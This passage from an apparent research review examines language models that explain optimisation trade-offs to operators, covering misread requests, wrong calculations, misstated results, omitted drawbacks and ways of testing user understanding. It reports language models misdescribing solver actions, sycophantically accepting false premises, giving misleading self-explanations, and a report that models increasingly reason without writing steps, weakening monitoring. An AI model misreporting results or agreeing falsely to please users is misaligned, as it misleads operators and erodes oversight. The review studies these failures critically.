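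An operator who wants to know when A becomes the better choice might therefore have to try different values. If they asked about an overload cost of €700,000, they would learn that B is still cheaper, at €44,000 against €47,000. At €800,000, A is cheaper, at €48,000 against €50,000. The break-even point must lie in between, and a few more questions would bring them close to it, at €760,000. A language model could run the whole series by itself, or a designer could write a function that finds break-even points, but someone has to think of doing this.

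"What if" questions often change only a number. *ORPilot* (2026) proposes an agent that would separate changes in the data, such as 20% more demand in the third quarter, from changes in the structure of the problem. For a change in the data, the software would update a file and solve again without calling a language model, leaving the rest of the problem unchanged. That removes one source of mistakes for questions like "What if an overload costs €1 million?", but a language model would still have to work out which number the operator wants to change.

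A system can also answer "why not" by naming the requirements that conflict with the user's alternative. In *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026) add the alternative to the problem and ask the solver for a plan that includes it and still beats the recommended one. If the recommendation was optimal, no such plan exists, and the solver can extract a minimal set of constraints that rule out such a plan. Templates put each constraint into words, a program connects the constraints in a "graph of reasons", and a language model writes the explanation from the graph.

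One application plans university degrees. A student might ask why the plan includes Cybersecurity and not Computational Finance. They would learn that Cybersecurity teaches vulnerability research, which the job they want requires, while Computational Finance is optional and teaches nothing relevant to that job. That is probably more useful to the student than knowing how many points worse the other plan would score.

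It is less clear that such reasons would explain a trade-off. A's price of €40,000 is already higher than B's total expected cost of €32,000, so the solver can show that A loses without using the risk. A minimal set of constraints could therefore contain only A's price and the requirement to beat B. That explanation would be logically complete, but the operator would not learn from it that A is five points safer.

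### Turning a preference into solver settings

Some operators will want to steer the system instead of questioning it, with requests like "a bit safer, if it isn't too expensive". Solvers, however, need numbers. Ceyhan (2026), in *ParetoChat*, describes a system, developed at the food delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, in which a language model translates such requests into settings. It can choose among several ways of reducing many objectives to one. Where zᵢ is the value of objective *i* and lower values are better, they are:

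- **Weights:** minimise Σ wᵢ × zᵢ. This suits a request to balance cost and speed.
- **Priorities:** get the most important objective as low as possible, then the next one without giving up anything on the first.
- **Limits:** minimise one objective and keep each of the others below a ceiling, zᵢ ≤ εᵢ. This suits "faster, but no more than 10% dearer".
- **A target:** set a desired level rᵢ for each objective and minimise the largest of the weighted shortfalls wᵢ × (zᵢ − rᵢ).

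The solver returns one option, a language model presents it along with the settings that produced it, and the user reacts. In Ceyhan's example, the language model is probably one like Gemini 2.5 Pro, and there are 14 possible delivery plans, which the user cannot see. The user asks for a plan that balances cost and delivery time equally and gets one that costs €9,000 with an average delivery time of 36 minutes. They then ask for around 30 minutes and get 34 minutes for €25,000. They object that the cost has risen too much and ask for something in between. The language model turns the two earlier plans into limits, and the solver finds a plan that averages 35 minutes for €14,000.

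This is an easy way to explore a trade-off, but two of the replies need a closer look. In its reply to the first request, the system describes the weights as giving cost and time "equal importance". Before applying them, the software rescaled both objectives so that the full range of costs (€5,000 to €101,000) counts as much as the full range of times (30 to 50 minutes). Equal weights therefore value one minute at €4,800. The user never sees that figure and might well disagree with it. The figure also depends on options that nobody is likely to choose. Without the two most expensive plans, which cost €100,000 or more, a minute would be worth only €1,250, and the "balanced" plan would take 38 minutes and cost €6,000.

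The reply to the second request wrongly describes the software as having looked for a delivery time "as close as possible to your target of 30 minutes". A plan with exactly 30 minutes was available for €100,000, and Ceyhan explains that the system avoided it because the user had earlier shown an interest in balance. That may have been a sensible choice, but anyone reading the reply would conclude that 34 minutes was the best the company could do. The solver's figures are right, but the language model misdescribed what the solver did.

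Misreading a request can have similar effects. In a test on 449 real orders, a user asked ParetoChat to minimise the total delivery delay. The language model gave delivery delay a weight of 0.8 and the two other objectives 0.1 each, and the solver found a plan with 288 minutes of delay. The user then asked for the minimum the system could achieve and got the same weights and plan. Asking again produced a weight of 0.9 and a delay of 285 minutes. The language model put delivery delay strictly first only when the user named the priority-based method, which also gave 285 minutes. The first plan was only three minutes worse, but "minimise" and "give it 80% of the weight" are different instructions. Ceyhan concludes that the settings must stay visible so that users can correct them, which helps users who know what a weighted sum is.

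Some options are also never recommended, whatever weights are used. In the grid example, D is better than B only if a percentage point of risk is worth more than €11,000, and better than A only if it is worth less than about €5,300. These conditions cannot both be true, so no weight makes D the best choice. If the system responds to each request for "something between A and B" by changing the weights, the recommendation will jump from B to A at €7,600 per percentage point, and the operator may conclude that there is no middle option. A solver that accepts limits finds D at once if the operator wants a risk below 5% for less than €30,000. The software in Just Eat Takeaway's test accepted only weights and priorities.

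Ceyhan does not let users change the problem itself, for instance by adding a restriction. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) lets the language model edit the objectives and constraints, run the solver and summarise the result. The model must also determine when to ask a clarifying question, when to challenge an assumption and how to present a trade-off. An operator could mention that no crew can reach the substation before noon and get a plan that takes this into account. But they would have to check both that the model wrote the restriction correctly and that the reply describes the new plan correctly.

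### Keeping the results from the language model

A language model that reads the solver's results can misreport them. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) describes a system that prevents this by never showing the model the results. The system, called the Explainability Assistant, answers questions about a program that predicts heart disease. If a user asks what the program predicted for patient 42 and which features contributed most, the language model replies with a list of functions to run and a sentence saying what it will do, such as "I will retrieve the prediction for patient 42". It chooses the functions from a catalogue of twenty, here `predict(patient_id=42)` and `feature_importance_patient(patient_id=42)`.

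The assistant's own software then runs the functions, puts the results into prewritten templates and displays them next to the sentence. The language model never receives the results. Privacy was one reason for this design, since the company that runs the language model never receives patient records or anything calculated from them. Li and colleagues had a similar concern about business data. OptiGuide keeps that data in the solver and the database, but its language model does read the solver's output.

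The designs can be put in rough order, from those that give the language model the least freedom to those that give it the most:

| System | What the language model receives | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Sukkerd and colleagues | No language model | Nothing (fixed template) |
| Barbu and colleagues | The question and a list of functions | Function calls and a sentence about what it will do |
| Lera-Leri and colleagues | A graph of reasons | The explanation |
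| Fouilhé and colleagues | The question, then conflicts and correction sets | The formal question, then the explanation |
| Chen and colleagues | The question, then the results | A function call or code, then the explanation |
| Li and colleagues | The question, then the solver's output | Code, then the explanation |
| Ceyhan | The request, then the new option | Solver settings, then the explanation |
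| Drossman and colleagues | The request, the problem and the solver's output | Changes to the problem, then a summary |

Withholding the results from the language model guarantees that the user sees the figures the software calculated, but those figures may not answer the question if the model selects the wrong function. Some of the models that Barbu and colleagues tested also filled in patient 0 or patient 1 when the user had not named a patient, and their output did not mention it. A model with access to the results might detect that they were about the wrong person. This one has no access, but the interface lists the functions and their arguments, so the user can spot the error and rephrase the question.

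The drawback of the guarantee is that the system doesn't combine its results into one answer. One participant in the clinical study noticed that the assistant tended to answer a question about the single most important factor with a ranked table. A grid operator who asked whether the hospital on the line should change their mind might get a table of expected costs and another of break-even points, both correct, and would have to connect them without help. A designer could write a function and a template for that question, but operators will always come up with others.

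The system also has trouble with some follow-up questions. The language model receives the operator's earlier questions and a record of the functions it called, but not the results. It can work out who "the same patient" is, but it can't answer "What is wrong with the third one?" about a list of ten plans, or "Is that a lot?" about a figure, unless the operator names the plan or repeats the figure. They would have to do roughly the same with a dashboard.

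As a compromise, the language model could write whole sentences with gaps for the software to fill with figures. This would read better than a table, and the model still could not misstate the figures. But a sentence about a trade-off usually also needs words that convey whether a difference is large. Without access to the figures, the model has no basis for putting "only" before a gap that will read €380, or "as much as" before one that will read €38,000. If it leaves such words out, the operator has to judge whether the difference is large.

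## Whether the answers report costs, benefits and risks correctly

An answer about a trade-off can go wrong at four points. The language layer can misread the question, the software can calculate the wrong thing, the reply can misstate the result, or the reply can leave out a material drawback. In the grid example, where B is the cheaper option and A the safer one, the failures might look like this:

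| Failure | The operator asks | The reply | The mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread question | What if the risk is two points higher? | B is still €13,000 cheaper. | The operator meant B's risk, but the system raised A's as well. B's lead shrinks to €3,000. |
| Wrong calculation | What if an overload costs €1 million? | B is better, at €32,000 against €50,000. | The program applied the new cost only to A. B comes to €62,000. |
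| Misstated result | When would A be better? | If an overload costs less than €760,000. | The solver's answer was "more than". |
| Omitted drawback | Why B? | It costs €38,000 less than A. | An overload is six times as likely under B. |

Comparing each reply with the solver's output would reveal the error in the third but no errors in the others. The first two accurately report what the software calculated, and the fourth contains nothing false.

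Errors also accumulate across the four steps. If a system handled each step correctly 95% of the time and the errors were independent, only about 81% of its answers would be free of error. Most evaluations cover just one or two of the steps.

### Misread questions

Fouilhé and colleagues manually reviewed 100 randomly selected questions from their user study. In 91 of them, the language model correctly identified both the type of question and the goals it concerned. In most of the failures, the model asked for clarification unnecessarily, or a new calculation was needed but wasn't run. Users typically responded by asking for clarification, so these errors probably delayed them more than they harmed their understanding.

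Participants asked an average of 11.4 questions each, so at this rate the system misread about one question per person. Operators would have to type any unusual question, and the system may have read typed questions less accurately than the 91% suggests, because most questions in the study were clicked suggestions. If the sample had the same mix and the system read every clicked question correctly, it misread nine of about 38 typed questions, or nearly a quarter.

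Requests that express a preference are harder to score. Ceyhan gives no error rate for ParetoChat, but the published sessions on two sets of real delivery orders allow a rough count. The user asked seven times to minimise a single objective without naming a method, and the language model turned four of these requests into weighted sums, which can still give weight to the other objectives. Three of the four were repeated requests to minimise delivery delay, so they are hardly independent. The wording doesn't explain why the model treated requests differently, since it responded to "Now minimize delivery delay" by putting delay strictly first in one city but turned almost the same request into a weighted sum in the other.

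Reading the request correctly did not guarantee a good answer either. When the user finally named the priority-based method, the new plan had the same delivery delay and pickup duration as the previous one, and six minutes more pickup delay. The company's algorithm is not guaranteed to find the best plan, so when the user asked what the minimum was, the honest reply would have been that 285 minutes was the lowest delay found so far.

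### Wrong calculations

Chen and colleagues recruited 29 people with at least a year's experience in optimisation to write questions and answers about 24 optimisation problems, from oil refining to factory scheduling. OptiChat answered 84.3% of the 172 questions correctly with GPT-4.1 and 88.9% with o3, a reasoning model. It did worse on "why not" questions, which require the language model to write new code, answering 62.2% correctly with GPT-4.1 and 78.4% with o3. Operators who want to understand a trade-off are especially likely to ask these questions.

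Some errors are easy to notice because the program fails, as when the language model refers to a part of the problem that doesn't exist. Logic errors are harder to notice because the program runs normally but represents the user's alternative wrongly or changes the wrong quantity. They made up 21.9% of the errors with GPT-4.1 (roughly six wrong answers) and 65% with o3 (roughly twelve). o3, the better model, made fewer errors overall but probably more that looked like correct answers.

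Both models date from 2025, and current models write code much better. But the design of the system also made a large difference. When Chen and colleagues removed OptiChat's ready-made functions and had the models write all the code, both models' accuracy on sensitivity questions fell from 94.4% to zero.

Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Information Meets Large Language Models*, tested a system for what they call explainable operations research. They wrote ten changes to each of 30 business problems, such as a new limit on the number of aircraft. With GPT-4 Turbo and no worked example in the prompt, their system reached the correct result in 88.3% of the 300 cases, compared with 63.0% for the language model alone and 30.3% for OptiGuide. Adding one worked example raised these figures to 95.3%, 88.0% and 69.3%. Such large gains from one example suggest that accuracy measured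 in one setup may not carry over to another.

Like many researchers in this field, Zhang and colleagues counted a calculation as correct if it produced the right optimisation result. This can hide mistakes. Suppose the operator asks what happens if A's price rises to €50,000, and the program leaves it at €40,000. B has the lowest expected cost, €32,000, at either price, so the test would count the calculation as correct. But if the operator then asks how high the overload cost must be for A to become the better choice, the program will answer €760,000 instead of €960,000.

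*OptArgus* (2026) therefore treats a matching result as too weak a test and checks the objective, variables, constraints and code separately. *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (2026) inspected 359 numerically correct results from the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash. In four of them (1.1%), the mathematical model did not match the problem, so hidden errors inflated the score only slightly. They may matter more in conversation, where each further "what if" question is another chance for a hidden error to affect the result.

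### What a score for good explanations can hide

Zhang and colleagues also had a language model and human experts score the explanations from 0 to 10. Without a worked example, their system received 9.47 overall from both, while OptiGuide received 6.31 from the language model and 6.59 from the experts. Before scoring, they removed every case with a wrong calculation, reasoning that explaining a failure offers no meaningful insight.

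Operators can't remove the cases with wrong results, because they don't know which ones they are. An explanation of a wrong result might be just as clear and well organised as an explanation of a right one. The 9.47 figure covers only explanations of correct calculations, so it doesn't measure whether users would notice anything odd about explanations of incorrect ones.

The filter also makes the systems hard to compare. It would keep about 265 answers from the new system and 91 from OptiGuide, at the accuracies measured with GPT-4 Turbo and no example. OptiGuide's 91 would probably include a larger share of easy questions, so the gap in the quality of explanations could be wider than the gap in scores, or narrower if easy questions leave less to explain.

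An explanation can add unfounded claims to a correct calculation. In an example that Zhang and colleagues present as a strength of their system, limiting how many aircraft of two types an airline operates raises the minimum cost from $200,000 to $215,000. The reply reports this correctly but then rates the impact "around an 8" on a scale from 1 to 10. The solver calculated no such rating, and whether a 7.5% increase is serious depends on the airline's finances.

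The reply also gives a figure of 100 for the numerical changes in the model. This comes from a method that counts how many elements of the mathematical problem a question changes. The researchers use the count to measure how important a change is, but an operator who did the same would misjudge which changes matter. In the grid example, raising the cost of an overload to €1 million would alter only a couple of numbers but reverse the recommendation. Adding ten limits that no option comes close to breaking would count as a much larger change, yet have no effect.

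### Misstated results

OptiChat's accuracy figures mostly concern the steps before the reply. For every type of question except "why not", Chen and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the language model had chosen the right function and arguments. They report seeing no invented content in the replies when it had. OptiChat's functions usually return a few numbers that directly answer the question, so turning their output into an accurate reply is probably about as easy here as it gets.

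In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (2025), Feustel, Rach and colleagues examined how the answers were worded. They took 20 exchanges from real conversations about loan decisions and diabetes risk, in which the system had answered from templates. They then had an OpenAI model of the GPT-4 generation write alternative answers from the same information. Nine experts and 11 laypeople rated both versions from 1 to 5, though not everyone rated every exchange.

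The experts rated the language model's answers 3.82 for factual correctness and the templates 4.54. Laypeople rated them 3.79 and 3.59, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups found the language model's answers more coherent, plausible and useful than the templates.

The experts rated the language model and the template about equally when the answer rephrased a written argument, but when it explained which features had mattered most for a prediction, they gave the language model 2.35 and the template 4.55. The designers had flipped the axis of the underlying chart so that positive bars meant a good prediction. The prompt explained this, but the language model sometimes followed the usual convention and got the direction wrong. In the grid example, the equivalent error would be to report that a high overload cost favours B.

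These ratings are a rough measure at best. Agreement among the experts on factual correctness was 0.018, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, even though the calculation used only the three experts who agreed most. Agreement on feature importance was higher, at 0.295, so the finding about reversed directions is more credible than the overall average.

Comparing the answers with the original figures and counting the errors avoids this problem. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a checker for written explanations of predictions. For each feature, a language model extracts from the text the feature's value, whether it raised or lowered the prediction (the sign), and its rank in importance. The checker compares these with the original data, and a second component turns any mismatch into instructions for a correction. For the grid,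 giving B's risk as 0.6% would be a value error, presenting that risk as an advantage of B would be a sign error, and naming safety as the main reason for choosing B would be a rank error.

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, checked explanations from five language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The explanations were for people whom a prediction model had turned down for credit, promotion or a place at law school, or had assigned to remedial classes. They found plausible but false statements in the explanations and traced them to particular values in the data. The errors were more common for some social groups than for others because those values were more common in those groups. Using a more faithful language model removed these differences.

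An average error rate can be misleading if certain values trigger false statements. A grid company might test its system on a hundred ordinary afternoons and find almost no errors, then get a series of wrong answers on a day when electricity prices are negative.

### Omitted drawbacks

There is much less evidence about omissions. Fouilhé and colleagues say the main challenge in evaluating the part of their system that writes the replies is measuring whether a summarised explanation is correct, which they left outside the scope of their paper. Their 91% therefore shows that the system usually identified what users were asking, but not whether a short reply drawn from hundreds of goal conflicts included the ones that mattered.

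Omissions are hard to score because every short answer leaves something out, and somebody has to decide what it should have included. The checker for narratives does not address this problem. The language model may record a feature's value as missing if the text does not give one, so an explanation with no figures could presumably be scored as having no value errors.

Van den Bulck and colleagues measured coverage, or how much of the explanation dealt with each feature. When the prompt mentioned characteristics such as sex, age or race, the language models explained less to members of some disadvantaged groups or described their cases more negatively. The prediction model had not used these characteristics, and the prompt included this fact. Leaving the characteristics out of the prompt removed most of these differences.

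So what an explanation omits can depend on information unrelated to the calculation. A language layer for a control room might have access to an operator's job title, years of experience or earlier opinions about a plan. Testers could easily check whether any of these affects how much it reports about the risk under B by asking the same question on behalf of different operators.

For the grid, a rule about what counts as material might be that any comparison of two options must mention every objective on which the recommended one is worse, with the figures for both. "It costs €38,000 less than A" would fail this test automatically. However, the rule would not catch an explanation that omits that the 6% forecast is unreliable in high winds.

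### Questions with a false premise

An operator's question may also contain a mistake. Lera-Leri and colleagues asked a language model directly why a degree plan did not place a programming course in semester 3. Without checking whether the course could go there, the model wrongly replied that this would violate the prerequisites of other subjects. Lera-Leri and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, the reluctance of language models to contradict the user. Their own system gives the language model the solver's reasons, and the example explanation they show is correct and complete.

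This is a single example, so it shows only that the error can happen. In a control room, an operator who confuses the two options might ask, "Why is A so risky?" The correct reply is that A has the lower risk, but a language model that accepts the false premise could make up a reason, such as the power plant failing to respond in time.

A system might also change a correct answer when an operator objects. Told that B's risk is 6%, an operator might say it is surely closer to 2%. A good reply would explain that B's expected cost would be €12,000 at 2%, but that the forecast is still 6%. A sycophantic reply would agree that 6% was too high. The tests of OptiChat and of explainable operations research use separate questions with one answer each, so they can't show how often this happens.

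Developers ask their models to behave better than this. OpenAI's Model Spec, its guidelines for model behavior, has had honesty and transparency among its five central values since a revision in October 2026. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI also told models to express uncertainty, not to flatter users by agreeing with them, and not to withhold information that would materially change a user's understanding. In the equivalent document for its Claude models, called a constitution, Anthropic asks them to be no more and no less confident than the evidence justifies, to tell people things they may not want to hear, and to avoid creating false impressions through selective emphasis. By these standards, an answer that mentions B's price but not its risk is a failure of honesty if the omission misleads the operator. However, these documents describe the companies' aims and are not evidence of how often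 the models meet them.

### When the recommendation comes from a language model

In all the systems above, a solver or prediction model supplies figures that someone can compare with the answer. If a language model makes the recommendation itself, an operator who asks why gets more text from the same model, and there may be no underlying weights or expected costs to compare it with.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, considers it unlikely that such self-explanations come from genuine introspection. A model can give a coherent explanation for a wrong answer. Asking for an explanation can change the answer, and so can removing a comma from the question. A single explanation is therefore weak evidence of how the model reached its recommendation.

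One can still test whether a self-explanation helps people predict what the model will do. Suppose the model recommends B "because it is far cheaper". Someone who believes this would expect the model to switch to A if B's price rose to €39,000. If the model still recommends B at that price, the explanation was misleading.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a large experiment of this kind, in which other language models made the predictions. Overall, the explanations improved the predictions, but about 7% of the explanations from the most advanced models tested were highly misleading, meaning that every predictor that read them got the answer wrong. For two very small models, the figure was about 15%.

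Models sometimes explained a less influential factor worse than the most influential one. In a data set on breast cancer recurrence, explanations were most likely to mislead when the experimenters changed whether the patient had received radiation therapy. Changing the degree of malignancy, which influenced the answers most, made no particular difference to how likely explanations were to mislead. An operator who checks only whether the explanation is right about the main factor could miss errors about the others.

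Models can do a growing amount of work without writing it down, which limits what operators or engineers can learn from the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models in the test managed problems of six minutes at most.

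A person with a calculator can compare A with B in about a minute. A current model could therefore choose B without writing out the comparison, and any reasons it did write might not be the ones that determined its choice. The institute's result shows that models can do this, but not whether they do it when advising on a power grid.

A grid company can avoid part of the problem by running the model's recommendation through a conventional program that calculates the cost and risk of each option. The operator would still not know why the model recommended B, but could find out what they would give up by choosing it and when A would be better.

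### What would settle the question

A convincing test would use questions operators had typed themselves, including vague questions, questions with false premises and objections to correct answers. Before seeing the system's reply, engineers would work out each answer independently and list the drawbacks it must mention. They would then judge the final text, including in cases where the calculation was wrong, and record the step at which each error arose. They should count errors that reverse the choice between two options separately from those that change a cost by a few euros. They should also ask each question several times, because the replies can differ.

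A test of whether answers report costs, benefits and risks correctly would need more questions than existing tests have. A result of 91 correct out of 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 84% to 95%. A system would have to answer about 300 independent questions without a serious error to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of its answers contain one. To show that fewer than 0.1% do, it would have to answer about 3,000 without a serious error.

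Finally, a version of the system that uses fixed templates should answer the same questions. Templates can't misstate a figure, but this version could still misread a question or leave out a drawback. If a current language model made as few serious errors as the template version, there would be little reason left to deny operators its more flexible answers. If it made more, the record of where they arose would show which steps to leave to conventional software.

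## How understanding is tested against the actual trade-offs

An operator can misunderstand an answer that is accurate and complete, so researchers have to test what operators understand as well as check the answers. They have five main kinds of measure. The table applies them to the choice between option A, which costs €40,000 and carries a 1% chance of an overload, and the recommended option B, which costs €2,000 and carries a 6% chance.

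| Measure | What a researcher might ask the operator | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | How well do you understand why the system chose B? | People can feel sure and be wrong. |
| Questions about the system | How much does the system assume an overload would cost? | An operator may know the figures without being able to use them. |
| Predicting the system's choice | What will it recommend if A's price falls to €30,000? | An operator can predict the software perfectly and not notice that €500,000 is too low for this line. |
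| Judging whether a recommendation fits given preferences | If an overload would cost €900,000, is B the best option? | Operators may have no such figure in mind at work. |
| Quality of the final decision | Which option do you choose? | An operator who always follows the system does well whenever it is right. |

Measures of reliance, which compare how often people follow good and bad advice, belong with the last of these.

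### Self-ratings and questions with known answers

Self-ratings take seconds to collect, and they can strongly favour a new tool. *Orbit* (2024) presents a tool for designing search rankings that serve several objectives. In its user study, 91% of the participants who had the tool rated trade-offs easy to understand, compared with 50% of those who didn't. The tool's users also mentioned trade-offs 28 times while thinking aloud, compared with 15 in the other group. These mentions are better evidence than the ratings because they show what people did, but somebody who mentions a trade-off may still be wrong about which objective gains and which loses.

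Other studies found much smaller differences. *Transparent and Adaptive AI for Human-Guided Decision Support*, a 2026 doctoral presentation by Manai, compared a conversational interface with a notebook for tuning machine-learning models. Users rated their understanding of the trade-offs at 3.92 out of 5 with the interface and 3.83 with the notebook, and Manai treats such differences only as a sign of perceived usability. *A User Study on Contrastive Explanations for Multi-Effector Temporal Planning* (2024) reports ratings of 5.33 with explanations and 5.08 without for an AI-planned schedule of household appliances, a difference that could be due to chance. These ratings don't show whether the explanations taught people nothing or taught them something they didn't notice.

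Taking a test can also change how people rate their own understanding. Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, showed 271 people how a program picked restaurants for groups of friends in which one person's tastes differed from the others'. Participants rated their understanding before and after answering six questions about the program. The second ratings were lower, so a survey without the questions would have made their understanding look better.

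Even questions with right and wrong answers can overstate people's understanding if they cover only what an explanation contains. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) therefore added questions that could not be answered from the explanation. Their 316 participants, most of whom knew little about AI, looked at charts explaining an AI's scores for people who wanted a higher credit-card limit. One type of chart showed how much each detail had contributed to an applicant's score, but not whether the score would rise if one of those details increased. The correct answer to a question about such an increase was therefore "cannot tell from this explanation". Participants who had only this chart answered 67.6% of the answerable questions correctly, but only 28.7% of the unanswerable ones. With another type of chart, participants answered only 16.4% of the unanswerable questions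 correctly.

Interviews with nine other people suggest where such errors come from. One of them saw that three details had lowered an applicant's score and concluded that the values of those details were too low and the applicant should raise them. An operator could make a similar mistake on hearing that the risk of an overload accounts for €30,000 of B's €32,000 expected cost. The risk would have to rise from 6% to 8.6% to reverse the recommendation, but the operator could easily infer that a slight increase would be enough.

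In the main experiment, some participants could first question a chatbot, which told them what the chart could not show and then gave them an explanation that did answer their question. Xuan and colleagues then tested them on new applicants without the chatbot, so they had to rely on what they had learned. With the first type of chart, they now recognised 65.7% of the unanswerable questions. Their score on the answerable questions also rose, to 80.4%, so they had not simply become quicker to say "cannot tell". They spent about six extra minutes on the study, which may explain part of the gain. Yet they did not rate the charts as significantly easier to understand than the other participants did, so a survey would not have detected most of the improvement.

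### Predicting what the system will do

Waterschoot and colleagues asked participants to predict the program's choice for a new group of friends, to pick a change that would alter its choice, and to judge whether a given recommendation was correct. Without an explanation, participants answered 73% of the prediction questions, 52% of the change questions and 82% of the judgment questions correctly. The judgment questions were easier to guess because they had only two possible answers, while the others had at least four. If we assume exactly four and correct for guessing, participants did equally well at predicting and judging (about 64%) and much worse at finding a change (about 36%).

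To know what would change the choice, an operator has to know figures like the €760,000 at which A becomes better. The written explanations in this study named the rule the program had followed, for example that a restaurant had the highest total rating. They raised the uncorrected score on this task only from 52% to 54%. People may need practice applying a rule, or an explanation that gives the break-even point directly.

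Prediction tests also make people pay attention to the system, which they may not do at work. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports two online experiments that used the same 24 pictures of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. It explained each judgement by either showing four similar meals or listing the main ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's judgements. In the other, 102 people judged the meals themselves, 65 of them with the AI's recommendations and explanations.

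People who predicted the AI's judgement were right 64% of the time, whether the AI explained itself by showing similar meals or by listing ingredients, and 62% of them said they would prefer to work with the AI that showed similar meals. Among people who judged the meals themselves, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and the group also trusted it more. But when the AI was wrong, they made the right judgement only 48% of the time with the list, compared with 63% with similar meals.

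The prediction test would have given a designer no reason to prefer either explanation, and following the decision-makers' preference would have meant picking the one with which they caught fewer errors. Each person saw only three wrong recommendations per explanation, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

The researchers also watched 11 people judge the meals while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar meals, as most people in the prediction experiment had. The researchers suspect that talking about the explanations made participants think harder about them. Thinking aloud may have had the same effect in *Orbit*'s user study, and an operator who talks an observer through a decision may also show more understanding than one working alone.

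### Judging whether a recommendation fits

Sukkerd and colleagues tested whether people could tell that a recommendation was wrong for them. In their experiment, a robot had to deliver a package in a building quickly, without collisions or disturbing the occupants. It proposed a route, and participants judged whether this was the best one available under priorities the researchers had assigned them. The priorities were dollar costs for travel time (such as $1 per second), collisions and intrusiveness. Since the researchers could calculate the cheapest route at those prices, every judgement had one correct answer. The robot proposed that route in half of the scenarios, and in the other half it had planned with different, randomly drawn priorities.

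The researchers recruited 106 online workers in the United States and Canada, who first had to pass a test on applying the prices. Each participant judged three routes and worked out what each would cost, and could use a calculator. They also judged a deliberately easy case. Seven people failed these checks, which left 99 participants and 297 judgements. The 49 people in the control group saw each route on a map with its travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness. The other 50 saw the same information plus explanations in the "I could … instead" form, with one to three alternative routes.

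Explanations raised the odds of a correct judgement 3.8 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.03 to 7.12. The odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. Sukkerd and colleagues also write that people with explanations were 3.8 times more likely to be correct. That would mean the probability itself rose 3.8 times, which is impossible because someone who is right 68% of the time without an explanation would have to be right 258% of the time with one.

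The probabilities can be worked out from the published regression. For a typical participant and question,

log-odds of a correct judgement = 0.75 + 1.34 × E − 1.01 × M

where E is 1 if the person had explanations and M is 1 if the robot's priorities differed from theirs, and each is otherwise 0. A log-odds of x corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which gives:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
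|---|---|---|
| Robot shared the person's priorities | 68% | 89% |
| Robot had different priorities | 44% | 75% |

Without explanations, people approved the robot's route 68% of the time when it was the best one and 56% of the time when it was not, so they could barely tell the difference. They did slightly worse than chance when the robot's priorities differed from theirs. With explanations, they approved 89% of the best routes and only 25% of the others.

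The control group's confidence did not reflect this, averaging about 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 4 whether or not the robot shared their priorities. Explanations raised confidence by 0.42, which would be a bad sign if accuracy had not also risen.

Sukkerd and colleagues combined correctness and confidence into one score for each answer. A correct answer earned as many points as the person's confidence rating, and a wrong answer lost as many. Someone who was completely confident therefore scored +4 or −4, while a hesitant wrong answer might lose only one point. Without explanations, the average score was about 0.9 when the robot shared the person's priorities and −0.2 when it didn't. With explanations, the averages were 2.6 and 1.5.

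This score penalises confident errors, but it doesn't reward people for stating their doubts accurately. Someone with a 60% chance of being right can expect 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.8 points if they claim complete confidence, but only 0.2 if they give a more modest confidence of 1. Anyone who knew how the score worked and thought they were more likely right than wrong would claim complete confidence. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) describes "proper" scoring rules, under which people do best by reporting what they believe. Under one such rule, people state the probability q that their answer is right, and lose (1 − q)² points if it is right and q² if it is wrong. Someone with a 60% chance of being right then minimises their expected loss by saying 60%.

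The results don't establish that explaining a trade-off in words helps people understand it, because the explanations also contained alternative routes and their figures, which the control group did not receive. In the grid example, the control group would see B's price and risk and have to judge whether B was best if an overload cost €900,000. They could calculate B's expected cost of €56,000 but would have nothing to compare it with. The group given explanations would also receive A's figures and could work out that its expected cost was only €49,000.

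A table with one row for A and one for B would have supplied the same comparison. The control group could search the map for a better route but would have had to estimate its travel time, collisions and intrusiveness themselves. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people need to see the alternatives, but it doesn't show that sentences convey them better than a table. Testing that would have required a third group who saw the alternatives without the sentences. The experiment also provides no evidence about language models, because the sentences came from a template.

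### Scoring the final decision

Grid companies ultimately care about the decisions operators make, but a good decision can turn out badly. Hullman and colleagues therefore recommend scoring people on whether they made the best choice given what they knew. If an overload costs €500,000, B is the right choice even on the six afternoons in a hundred when the line overloads. An operator who puts the cost at €900,000 and picks B has made a mistake, even on the 94 afternoons when the line doesn't overload.

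Participants also need enough information to find the best choice and to know how the researchers will score them. Otherwise some might minimise spending while others avoid overloads regardless of expense, and the researchers could mistake a difference in goals for a difference in understanding. Hullman and colleagues examined 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that claimed to have found flaws in people's judgement. Only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition to support such a claim. Fouilhé and colleagues tied pay to the goal by giving participants £4.20 and up to £5 more, depending on the value of the best plan they reached.

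Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value an explanation by how much it improves decisions. They distinguish three quantities:

- the best result anyone could achieve with the explanation
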